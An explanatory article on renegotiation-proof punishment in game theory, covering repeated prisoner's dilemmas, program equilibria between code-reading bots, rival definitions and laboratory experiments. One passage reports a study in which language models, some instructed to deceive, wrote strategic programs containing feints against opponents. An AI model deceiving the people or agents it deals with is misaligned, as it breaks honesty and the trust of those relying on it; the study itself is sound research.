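# Renegotiation-proof punishment between programs that can be rewritten

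## Punishment, programs that read each other, and rewriting

Game theorists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the parties would never agree to call it off. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. But retaliation often hurts both of them, so after one has cheated, both may prefer to carry on as before. A party who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Economists worked out much of the theory in the late 1980s, for players who choose their moves afresh in every period.

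A similar problem can arise when two players each hand a decision to a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. The code can contain a punishment clause, which sets what to play against a player whose code breaks the agreement. The computer runs the clause, so nobody has to decide at the time whether to punish. But people can usually edit code, and a player who can still edit the clause may have the same reasons to drop the punishment as a player who never wrote it down. Below, the deviator is the player who departs from the agreed play, and the punisher is the player who is supposed to respond.

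### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

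Defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector). Two self-interested players who play once will therefore both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome is better for both players.

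Now let the same two players meet in infinitely many periods, each able to see everything that has happened so far. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures their patience. A payoff that arrives one period later counts for d times as much as the same payoff now. (One can also read d as the chance that there will be another period at all.) If a player receives g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, the average discounted payoff is

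(1 − d) × (g₁ + d·g₂ + d²·g₃ + …).

The factor 1 − d puts the total back on the scale of a single period, so that getting 2 forever is worth exactly 2. The same number splits into a present part and a future part:

average payoff = (1 − d) × (payoff now) + d × (continuation payoff),

where the continuation payoff is the average discounted payoff a player expects from the next period onward. Punishment works on the second term. It lowers the deviator's continuation payoff by enough to outweigh whatever the deviator gains today.

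The simplest strategy that does this is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. If both players follow it, each gets 2. A player who defects gets 3 once, and after that can do no better than 0, because the other player will never cooperate again. Cheating is therefore worth 3(1 − d), and it fails to pay when

3(1 − d) ≤ 2, that is, when d ≥ 1/3.

Staying honest is worth 2. Cheating is worth only 0.3 when d = 0.9, but it is worth 2.4 when d = 0.2, so the threat no longer deters it.

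That calculation shows that grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium for d of at least 1/3, but Nash equilibrium is a weak test of a threat. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the test does not cover whether the punisher would want to carry it out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium does, because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the rest of the game after every possible history, including histories that nobody expects to reach.

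Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, shows the difference. With these payoffs, two players who follow it have no reason to cheat as long as d is at least 1/3. But suppose d is above 1/3 and player 2 cheats anyway. Tit for tat then has the players take turns defecting, starting with player 1. Player 1 would receive 3, −1, 3, −1, …, for an average of (3 − d)/(1 + d), which is less than 2. By ignoring the offence and cooperating, player 1 would get 2 in every period. So player 1 would drop the punishment without needing player 2's agreement, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

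Grim trigger passes this test. Once both players are defecting forever, a player who goes back to cooperating alone gets −1 instead of 0 in that period and changes nothing afterwards. Players can also sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. By the folk theorem for repeated games, if the players in this game are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than 0 is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

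Subgame perfection rules out only cases where, as Farrell and Maskin put it, a single player would wish to back out. Grim trigger's punishment hurts the punisher as much as the deviator, so both players may wish to abandon it together.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, then p takes q's source code as input and outputs player 1's action, and q takes p's source code and outputs player 2's action. The underlying game is played once with these actions, and the payoffs come from the table above. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

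*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the idea and proved a general theorem about the payoffs it can produce. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz uses the fact that a program is both a list of instructions and a file, which another program can read and compare with its own. This idea goes back to John von Neumann's early work on computers.

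CliqueBot does this most directly. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which uses the name CliqueBot, credits J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee with presenting such a program before Tennenholtz did.

Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other program, the codes differ, so player 1's CliqueBot defects. Player 2 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The pair is therefore an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play the game only once.

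The argument no longer depends on the discount factor. Under grim trigger, the deviator always collects 3 before the punishment begins, so only patient players can rely on it. CliqueBot reads the deviator's code before choosing its own action, so it punishes the deviation in the same play and the deviator never gets the 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both players submit a program that defects against everyone, neither can gain by submitting something else.

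Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends the construction to every finite game. A set of payoffs is attainable in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it with independent (possibly randomized) strategies and it gives each player at least the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In his proof, all players submit the same program, which contains a punishment clause for each player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs play the strategies that hold that player to the minimax payoff.

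This theorem depends more on code being fixed than the CliqueBot example suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested punisher would defect in a single play anyway. In other games, holding a deviator to the minimum payoff can hurt the punisher, who would then prefer to do something else. A program equilibrium allows such threats because it is only a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and the threats are credible because the computer will run the code as submitted.

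It is an open question how often real interactions look like this. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest that possible cases include AI agents whose code is visible to other agents, smart contracts, and human institutions with transparent rules.

### Cooperating on a proof

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself with even a tiny, irrelevant change, such as an added comment. This weakness arises because the punishment clause responds to the other program's text, and programs that would behave identically can have different texts.

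*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that bases its choice on the other program's behaviour instead. The paper calls it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. It searches all proofs of up to k characters, in a fixed formal system, for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. Barasz and colleagues had earlier analysed a version called FairBot, which has no limit on proof length.

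Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on, seemingly without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% expected the proof search to run out and the programs to defect.

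The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies the theorem with φ as the sentence "both programs cooperate". The formal system can verify from the code that if a proof of φ exists, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so a proof of φ does exist, and both programs cooperate. Because DupocBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, it needs a bounded form of the theorem, which guarantees that the argument holds when k is above some threshold. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as part of an open problem.

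*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. DupocBot cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k. It never cooperates, at any k, with a program that defects against it, because a sound formal system proves only true statements. Together, these two properties make a pair of DupocBots an equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 0, and one who switches to a program that cooperates gets at most 2.

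They also settled a match that Critch and colleagues had left open, between DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. At every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what a program does when it can prove nothing.

CliqueBot punishes any edit a player makes to a program after agreeing on it, even a change to a single space. DupocBot allows edits as long as the new code still cooperates and DupocBot can find a proof of that within its limit.

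### One-sided and joint rewriting

In Tennenholtz's definition and the one Duclaux and colleagues use, each player picks a program once and the computer runs it. The punishment looks automatic because neither definition gives anyone a chance to reconsider, but in practice software changes all the time.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied such changes experimentally. Language models wrote programs to play a ten-period prisoner's dilemma (with slightly different payoffs) or a grid game with similar incentives, and the exercise was repeated ten times. Before writing each new program, a model could read its opponent's previous one. The models revised their programs strategically. Those told to seek high payoffs without deceiving anyone relied heavily on countermeasures, while only those told to deceive where it helped wrote programs containing feints.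 The models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

Each model in that experiment changed only its own program. This is one-sided rewriting, which depends on whether a player gains from changing its program while the other's stays the same. In joint rewriting, both players agree to a change, as two firms might amend a contract, and they do so when both gain.

One-sided and joint rewrites can help in different situations. Suppose two players have each submitted a program that always defects. A one-sided rewrite helps neither of them, because no program can get more than 0 against one that always defects. A joint rewrite in which both switch to CliqueBot takes them from 0 each to 2 each. Once both programs are CliqueBots, no joint rewrite can make both players better off, because no outcome in the table gives both more than 2. A one-sided rewrite also fails to help if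 the other program will read the new code, but a player who can switch to a defecting program after the other CliqueBot has read the old code gets 3.

With one-sided rewriting, the question for code is thus whether a single player would back out, as it is for strategies under subgame perfection. Joint rewriting corresponds to renegotiation, in which both players agree after a deviation to switch from the planned continuation to one they both prefer. Suppose player 1 has submitted CliqueBot, player 2 has submitted a program that always defects, and each has seen the other's code. If the programs run as they stand, both players get 0. If the players can still change the code together before it runs, the threat in CliqueBot's punishment clause is credible only to the extent that they are unwilling to agree on something better.

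## How renegotiation undoes a punishment

Economists first met this problem in repeated games, where the players can talk again after every period. Farrell and Maskin illustrate it with grim trigger. Suppose two players follow it in the prisoner's dilemma and player 1 defects anyway. Both must now defect forever and get 0 each. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but player 2 can suggest that they overlook the defection and go back to cooperating, which would give each of them 2 from then on. Punishing player 1 wouldn't undo player 2's loss, so both have a reason to agree.

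Player 1 can foresee this before defecting. If forgiveness will follow, defecting brings 3 once and 2 in every later period, for an average of

(1 − d) × 3 + d × 2 = 3 − d.

For every d below 1, this is more than the payoff of 2 from staying honest, so the threat deters nobody, however patient the players are. The table shows the deviator's average payoff when both players carry out the punishment and when they forgive.

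| Discount factor d | Staying honest | Cheating, then both defect forever | Cheating, then both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.03 | 2.01 |

With forgiveness, the gain from cheating shrinks as d rises, but it never turns into a loss.

A game with a last period shows the cost of this more cleanly, because one can work backwards from the end. Debraj Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, has two players play the following game twice:

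| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single play, both choosing B and both choosing C are Nash equilibria. Both choosing A is not, because either player could switch to B and get 5. If the players can talk only once, at the start, they can still get A in the first period by agreeing to play B in the second period if both kept to A, and C if either did not. Keeping to the agreement gives a player 4 + 3d and breaking it gives 5 + d, so the agreement holds when d is at least 1/2.

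If the players can talk again before the second period, they have no reason to settle for 1 each when another equilibrium gives them 3 each, whatever happened in the first period. Breaking the agreement then yields 5 + 3d, which is always more than the 4 + 3d from keeping it, so the players can no longer sustain A. The best they can do is play B twice, so the extra chance to talk leaves each of them with 1 less than before.

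### A circular argument

In Ray's game the reasoning stops there, because playing B in the last period is an equilibrium regardless of what came before. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is harder because the players want to return to mutual cooperation, which is possible only under a threat of punishment. If both know that they will forgive every defection, each does best to defect in every period, so player 2's offer to carry on as before is worthless.

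But this restores the threat. If the players cannot get cooperation back, they have nothing better than mutual defection to agree on, so they have no reason to call off the punishment. A player who expects permanent defection after cheating will not cheat, which makes cooperation sustainable again. Once it is sustainable, though, the players can also agree to return to it after a defection, which removes the threat and starts the argument over.

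Farrell and Maskin object to the way grim trigger breaks the circle. Defending grim trigger means holding that the players can sustain cooperation but would give it up for good after one offence. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who really believe cooperation is sustainable will not renounce it just because one of them cheated once, even if they had agreed to. They also point out that economists already assume something similar about the start of a game. A repeated game usually has a great many equilibria, and theorists tend to study the good ones, as if the players had talked beforehand and picked one. If talk leads to good outcomes before the game, it should do so during the game as well.

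Further analysis requires an assumption about which agreements the players consider available when they renegotiate. The definitions in this literature differ mainly in that assumption.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

An equilibrium of a repeated game specifies a continuation after every possible history. Farrell and Maskin's minimal condition involves only these continuations, which the players have already agreed to. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuations Pareto-dominates another.

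The reason for the condition is that players who agree on an equilibrium have accepted that they would play each of its continuations if the history leading to it occurred. If one of those continuations would give both players more than the one they are due to play now, they can switch to it, and neither can object that it isn't credible, since it is part of their own plan.

Grim trigger has only two continuations, one worth 2 to each player and the other worth 0, so it fails at every discount factor. Making the punishment milder does not help. Suppose the players respond to a defection by both defecting for one period and then cooperating again. With d = 0.9, the punishment is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to each of them when it begins. That is enough to deter cheating, which brings 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.92 instead of 2. But once the punishment is due, both players would rather have 2 than 1.8,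 so they would skip it. The same is true of any punishment in which both players defect for a while before cooperating again.

A switch counts as renegotiation only if both players gain from it. If the punisher does at least as well during the punishment as before it, she gains nothing by switching back, so the punishment stands. Punishments of this kind make cooperation possible in a WRP equilibrium.

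Farrell and Maskin present the condition as a middle position on how much past play can affect future play. If it had no effect, no threat would work, and repeating the game would achieve nothing. Subgame perfection allows a large effect, since an old offence can lead to a continuation that both players dislike, as long as neither can escape it alone. In a WRP equilibrium, an offence can still determine which player does well from then on, but it cannot leave both worse off than they would be under another part of their own agreement.

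Every game has at least one WRP equilibrium. The players can repeat any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period, regardless of what has happened. This is subgame-perfect, because no one can gain by deviating in the current period and nothing anyone does affects later ones. The continuation is the same after every history, so the players have no better one to switch to. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting forever from the start is therefore WRP, although defecting forever as a punishment for breaking off cooperation is not.

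How much players lose by satisfying the condition depends on the game. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies a game in which it makes them worse off. An expert, such as a senior official, repeatedly advises a decision-maker, such as a minister, who has no other source of information. Their interests partly conflict. The decision-maker would most like to hear the whole truth every time and use it entirely for his or her own ends. The obvious threat, never to listen again after a single lie, works in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient and the truth eventually comes out.

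Ignoring the expert hurts both sides, though, and they would rather start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to a parent who has threatened never again to believe a child who lies, but does not really want to carry out the threat. They prove that in every WRP equilibrium the decision-maker falls short of the ideal by at least some fixed amount. In the equilibria that are best for the decision-maker, the expert can be truthful, but the decision-maker has to compromise on how to use the information. In a standard version of the model, the decision-maker's best WRP payoff also falls as the expert's bias grows, whereas the best subgame-perfect payoff is the same however biased the expert is.

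### Strong renegotiation-proofness

Defecting forever from the start shows why Farrell and Maskin call the condition weak. Two players who do this get 0 each, even if another WRP equilibrium would give them 2 each. The definition doesn't allow a switch to the better equilibrium because it isn't part of their plan, but players who can talk could propose it.

Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter condition. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof, or SRP, if no other WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates any of its continuations. They exclude equilibria that are not WRP from the comparison because a plan that players would renegotiate is not a real alternative. For example, a player cannot justify abandoning a punishment by pointing to grim trigger's payoff of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient players, permanent defection is not SRP, because some WRP equilibria give both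 players more than 0.

Unlike WRP equilibria, SRP equilibria do not always exist. Farrell and Maskin's example is a price war between two firms that make the same product at no cost, where the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. Punishing firm 1 without also hurting firm 2 requires prices at which firm 2 earns a good profit and firm 1 cannot. This is impossible with fixed prices, because firm 1 could charge slightly less than firm 2 and take almost all of that profit. So firm 2 has to choose its price at random, so that firm 1 doesn't know which price to undercut. But most of the prices firm 2 might pick earn less than the best price, so the punishment wastes some of the profit the two firms could have shared.

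Because of that waste, there is an agreement that both firms prefer to the punishment. Farrell and Maskin prove that no single equilibrium in this example is SRP for all discount factors close to 1. They also state, without giving the longer proof, that no SRP equilibrium exists when the firms are patient enough. SRP equilibria do exist in the other three games they work through, including the prisoner's dilemma.

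They concede that the condition may be too strict. It rejects an equilibrium if any WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates one of its continuations. But some WRP equilibria are not credible, and an agreement should not be rejected for looking worse than one the players could not keep. On their account, every SRP equilibrium is credible and every credible equilibrium is WRP, so the right definition lies somewhere between the two. They mention one candidate, which compares an equilibrium with as large a set of WRP equilibria as possible while ensuring that at least one equilibrium survives. Such an equilibrium exists at every discount factor.

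### Rival definitions

Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray worked on the same problem independently of Farrell and Maskin and also published in 1989. Their internal consistency condition is the same as WRP, but they strengthen it differently.

Bernheim and Ray compare whole sets of equilibria. By Farrell and Maskin's account, one internally consistent set directly dominates another if some equilibrium in the first is better for both players than some equilibrium in the second. Ideally the players would pick a set that no other set directly dominates, but this is the SRP condition again, and such a set may not exist. So Bernheim and Ray also count indirect domination, through a chain of sets that each directly dominate the next. They call a set consistent if it dominates, directly or indirectly, every set that dominates it, and a consistent set always exists.

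Suppose there are only three internally consistent sets, P, Q and R. Q directly dominates P, R directly dominates Q, and P directly dominates R. Each set is directly dominated, but all three are consistent. Players who are due to carry out a punishment in P might notice that Q offers both of them something better, but stay with P because R in turn offers something better than Q. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this reasoning would always persuade the players, especially when Q is itself consistent, though they grant that any way of strengthening WRP runs into difficulties. Another odd consequence of the concept is that only cyclic behaviour is consistent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at some intermediate discount factors.

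Ray's lecture notes raise a doubt about internal consistency. Suppose the players believe that some internally consistent set describes how they will play from tomorrow on. They may then be able to use the differences between its members as rewards and punishments to support an outcome today that is better for both players than some of those members. If so, their belief about future play does not fit how they would play today, even though the set passes the WRP test.

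David Pearce proposed a different condition in a 1987 paper. As Farrell and Maskin describe it, he allows one part of an agreement to be better for both players than another part. But he requires that the players have no other self-sustaining set of equilibria in which even the worst member is better for both than some continuation of their agreement. One way to understand this is that players who are about to punish would prefer to cooperate, but they decide by asking whether they could manage in general without punishments this severe.

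The one-period punishment from earlier shows the difference, though the example is not Pearce's own. With d = 0.9, grim trigger fails his test as well, because its punishment is worth 0 to each player, and the players could instead rely on a single period of mutual defection, under which neither ever expects less than 1.8. The one-period punishment fails the WRP test because 2 is more than 1.8. Pearce would not accept that as an objection, since the players get 2 only because they are prepared to go through a punishment worth 1.8. The punishment would fail his test only if there were another self-sustaining arrangement in which both players always expect more than 1.8. Pearce found that, as the players become very patient, this form of renegotiation-proofness barely lowers the payoffs they can achieve.

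The disagreement is largely about what forgiving an offence implies for the future. Under WRP, the players can drop a punishment and return to cooperation as if the next threat would still work, whereas under Pearce's condition they take into account that whatever they switch to will need punishments too.

Some economists have also questioned whether the original agreement loses its force once the players renegotiate, as Farrell and Maskin assume. In a 1988 paper by de Marzo, which Farrell and Maskin survey, a social norm backs the agreement and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. Far more threats then survive renegotiation, and in a class of two-player games, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minimax payoff.

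Working with a similar norm in 1989, Asheim found that players may even reject forgiveness. Suppose player 1 has cheated, the planned punishment would hurt both players, and they agree to overlook the offence. Player 2 can then cheat, hurting player 1 more than the punishment would have, and insist on following the norm. Under the norm, both players have just deviated by failing to carry out the punishment, and simultaneous deviations carry no penalty, so player 2 goes unpunished. Player 1, foreseeing this, may prefer to take the punishment.

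Economists have not settled on one of these definitions. Kivinen and Kuzmics report that economists mostly agree an equilibrium must at least be WRP to withstand renegotiation, but disagree somewhat about what else to require. They use WRP partly for this reason. Their main result is about what players cannot achieve, so it also holds under any stricter definition.

### More than two players

Farrell and Maskin can extend their results mathematically to three or more players, but they are not convinced that their two concepts are the right ones for such games. Under both definitions, the players abandon a punishment only if all of them gain. That is reasonable with two players, because a joint change needs both, but with more players a smaller group can make its own deal.

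Three firms might agree to keep prices high. If firm 1 cheats, firms 2 and 3 are supposed to respond with a price war that hurts firms 1 and 2 but benefits firm 3. The punishment could count as renegotiation-proof because firm 3 would refuse to call it off. But firms 1 and 2 might agree between themselves to change their own prices, whatever firm 3 wants. Farrell and Maskin conclude that a definition for larger groups would also have to rule out such side deals, but they do not offer one.

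### Talking after a deviation in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the basic argument by letting people talk after someone has cheated and checking whether they cooperate less. In an infinitely repeated game, the prediction depends on the definition of renegotiation-proofness, so some researchers have used short games, where every definition gives the same prediction.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a two-period game in which renegotiation should destroy cooperation entirely. Two players, acting as competing firms, each choose a low, medium or high price in each period. In period 1, two high prices give each player 60. A player who undercuts a high price with a medium one gets 114 and leaves the other with −24. Two low prices give each player 15, and this is the only Nash equilibrium if period 1 is played alone. In period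 2, each player does best by matching the other's price, so there are three equilibria. Each player gets 30 if both choose low, 90 if both choose medium and 120 if both choose high.

Two players who both choose high prices throughout get 180 each. A player who cheats by choosing medium in period 1 gets a total of 144 if both then choose low, 204 if both choose medium, and 234 if both choose high. So only choosing low deters cheating, and it also leaves the punisher 90 worse off than if both chose high. If the players can talk before period 2, theory predicts that they will agree on high whatever happened in period 1, and that nobody will therefore choose high in period 1.

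The experiment had 346 participants in five groups. Each person played the game up to 20 times with changing partners, and nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds. By round 10, 86% were choosing low in period 1. From round 11, one group still could not communicate, two could send messages from a short prepared list before period 1, one could chat freely before period 1, and one could chat freely before both periods.

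Collusion rose in all four groups that could communicate, but it soon collapsed in the two that could send only prepared messages. In the group that could chat only before period 1, collusion fell and then recovered, and by round 20, 72% of the group were choosing high in period 1. The group that could also chat between the periods, and so could renegotiate, colluded the most, and its collusion did not decline.

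This is the opposite of the prediction, even though the participants renegotiated much as the theory describes. After one player had cheated, somebody proposed choosing high in period 2 in 89% of conversations, and 64% of the pairs who heard this proposal then did so. Among players who could renegotiate and whose partner had cheated, 65% chose high in period 2, compared with 45% in the group that could chat only at the start. Participants who could renegotiate also explicitly threatened to respond with low prices in about 2% of their opening conversations, compared with 14% in the other chat group. Cheating on an agreement increased a player's points on average, and by rounds 15 and 16 the gain was 35 points.

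Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat gave people another way to punish. Of the players whose partner had cheated on an agreement to collude, 73% scolded the partner, often with swearing. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Scolding cost the players no money, so they had no reason to negotiate it away, and they could scold a cheater and still agree on high prices.

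The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 people in the group, 56 were never scolded, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. Cooper and Kühn call it an educated guess that these people behaved well to avoid being scolded. The other 20 broke about half of their agreements, and did so no less often after a scolding. Cooper and Kühn warn that the result may not carry over to companies, where people might not think it wrong to break such an agreement.

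Other experiments with multi-stage games had results closer to the theory. In *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, Andersson and Wengström (2012) found that messages before the game raised cooperation significantly when players could not talk again during it. The increase was significantly smaller when they could. Cooper and Kühn point out that this experiment restricted what players could say, which would have made scolding impossible. When they gave one of their own groups that used prepared messages a chance to renegotiate, collusion did not change.

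Prepared messages are a poor substitute for conversation in another way. In the group that could use them to specify a punishment, participants named the medium price in 90% of their explicit threats, and that price is too mild to make cheating unprofitable. In a follow-up, *Communication and Cooperation* (2016), Cooper and Kühn let people exchange several rounds of such messages. Participants reached agreements more often but did not cooperate more. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two sets of results is due to restricted messages.

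More recent studies use the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation Under Uncertainty*, varied whether players could talk once or before every round, and how reliably they could observe each other's moves. Talking once was enough for a high and stable rate of cooperation when observation was reliable, but players needed to keep talking to maintain cooperation when it was not. The chance to talk after a deviation did not make cooperation collapse in either case. This is weaker evidence against the theory than Cooper and Kühn's result, however, because cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma does not require punishments that hurt both sides. Dvorak and Fehrler construct renegotiation-proof equilibria for their game.

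*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the same payoffs with 234 participants, most of whom played against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. A separate group chatted with another person before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the chatbot as often. The chatbot began by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and seldom defected first. There was therefore rarely anything to renegotiate, which is probably why chatting with it before every round made little difference compared with chatting once per game.

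Anwar and Georgalos also found that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When they had threatened to punish a defection and their partner defected, they carried out the threat only about half the time.

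## Punishments that survive renegotiation

A punishment can survive renegotiation if it leaves the punisher better off than forgiveness would.

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme 1986; journal version 1989) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff, using punishments that the punisher always profits from carrying out. These outcomes pass a test of renegotiation-proofness that Joseph Farrell proposed in 1983. Farrell had conjectured that only permanent defection would pass it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

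### One round of payback

The simplest punishment of this kind lasts one round. Suppose two players have been cooperating and player 1 defects. In the next round, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, so player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. After that, both cooperate again. If player 1 defects during the punishment round, the punishment starts again in the following round. If player 2 cheats instead, the roles are reversed.

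When the punishment begins, the continuation payoffs are

deviator: (1 − d) × (−1) + d × 2 = 3d − 1,

punisher: (1 − d) × 3 + d × 2 = 3 − d.

With d = 0.9, player 1 expects 1.7 and player 2 expects 2.1. Player 1 would like to skip the punishment and get 2, but player 2 would lose 0.1 by agreeing, so the proposal fails. Neither continuation is better for both players than the other, which is what weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) requires.

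Player 1 must also be willing to accept the punishment. If player 1 refuses by defecting while player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 in that round and faces the same punishment in the next. Refusing is therefore worth d(3d − 1), while accepting is worth 3d − 1. Accepting is at least as good when 3d − 1 ≥ 0, or d ≥ 1/3. Player 2 has no reason to deviate, since player 2 gets 3, the highest payoff in the table, and cooperation resumes afterwards.

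The threat must also deter cheating to begin with. A player who defects gets 3 once and then faces the punishment, for an average of

3(1 − d) + d(3d − 1) = 3 − 4d + 3d².

This is (3d − 1)(1 − d) less than the 2 from staying honest, so once again cheating brings no gain when d ≥ 1/3.

| Discount factor d | Staying honest | Cheating, then accepting punishment | Deviator's payoff from the punishment on | Punisher's payoff from the punishment on |
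|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 2.01 |

Grim trigger has the same threshold of 1/3, and no strategy can sustain constant cooperation below it, because grim trigger uses the harshest punishment available. The chance to renegotiate therefore doesn't raise the threshold in this game. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledged van Damme's correction and confirmed that cooperation survives at the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

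The punishment also passes the stricter test of strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP). The players' combined payoff drops from 4 to 2 during the punishment round, but no feasible outcome gives both player 1 more than 1.7 and player 2 more than 2.1, so no alternative, inside their agreement or outside it, would make both better off.

Farrell and Maskin point out that most games are less convenient than this one, in which player 2 can hold player 1 to the minimax payoff of 0 and earn 3 while doing so. That is more than she could get from any agreement player 1 would accept, since she gets at most 8/3 when player 1 gets at least 0.

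*It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even among prisoner's dilemmas, one round of payback has the same threshold as grim trigger only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator equals the loss from cooperating against a defector. Both are 1 in the table used here. If the payoff from cooperating against a defector were −3 instead, grim trigger would still work from d = 1/3, but accepting one round of payback would be worth 5d − 3, so the deviator would refuse unless d were at least 0.6.

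### Payback in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues call this strategy Payback and looked for it in an experiment that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had published in 2012. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had an 87.5% chance of being followed by another. In five of the six versions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/16 or 1/8. Players saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. Depending on the version, cooperating gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times what it cost the cooperator.

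Such errors make the form of a punishment matter more. Players then have to punish even when nobody meant to cheat, which lowers what they earn. Two players using grim trigger stop cooperating for good after one slip, and two using tit for tat take turns defecting until another slip ends the cycle. Two players using Payback cooperate again after one round unless there is another error. With a benefit of 4 per unit of cost and an error rate of 1/8, Bigoni and colleagues calculate that a player can expect a total of 38.8 if both use Payback, 30.6 if both use tit for tat and 19.6 if both use grim trigger. Without errors, the total is 48 under all three.

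Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had estimated which mix of eleven strategies best fitted the participants' choices, and tit for tat did fairly well. This was puzzling because tit for tat is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium in any of the six versions. Bigoni and colleagues repeated the estimate with Payback, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in all six, added to the list. Payback accounted for 17% of participants in the version without errors and 7% to 15% in the others. Tit for tat's share fell from 14% to 0 in the version without errors, and it almost disappeared in four of the six versions.

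Tit for tat and Payback are harder to tell apart in the data than those figures suggest. When Bigoni and colleagues cut the list to always cooperating, always defecting, grim trigger, tit for tat and Payback, they attributed 19% of participants to tit for tat and 23% to Payback in the version without errors. Dropping either of these two strategies made little difference to how well the list fitted the data.

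Payback also helps to explain when people cooperated. In the versions with an error rate of 1/8, first-round cooperation rose most, from 54% to 75%, when the benefit-to-cost ratio went from 1.5 to 2. Payback becomes a better choice than always defecting over the same range, for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy. For tit for tat, the change comes only between 2 and 2.5.

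The experiment was designed to study errors, so it cannot show that people choose Payback because it survives renegotiation. It does suggest that many people punish in a way that compensates the victim and then ends.

### Which agreements patient players can keep
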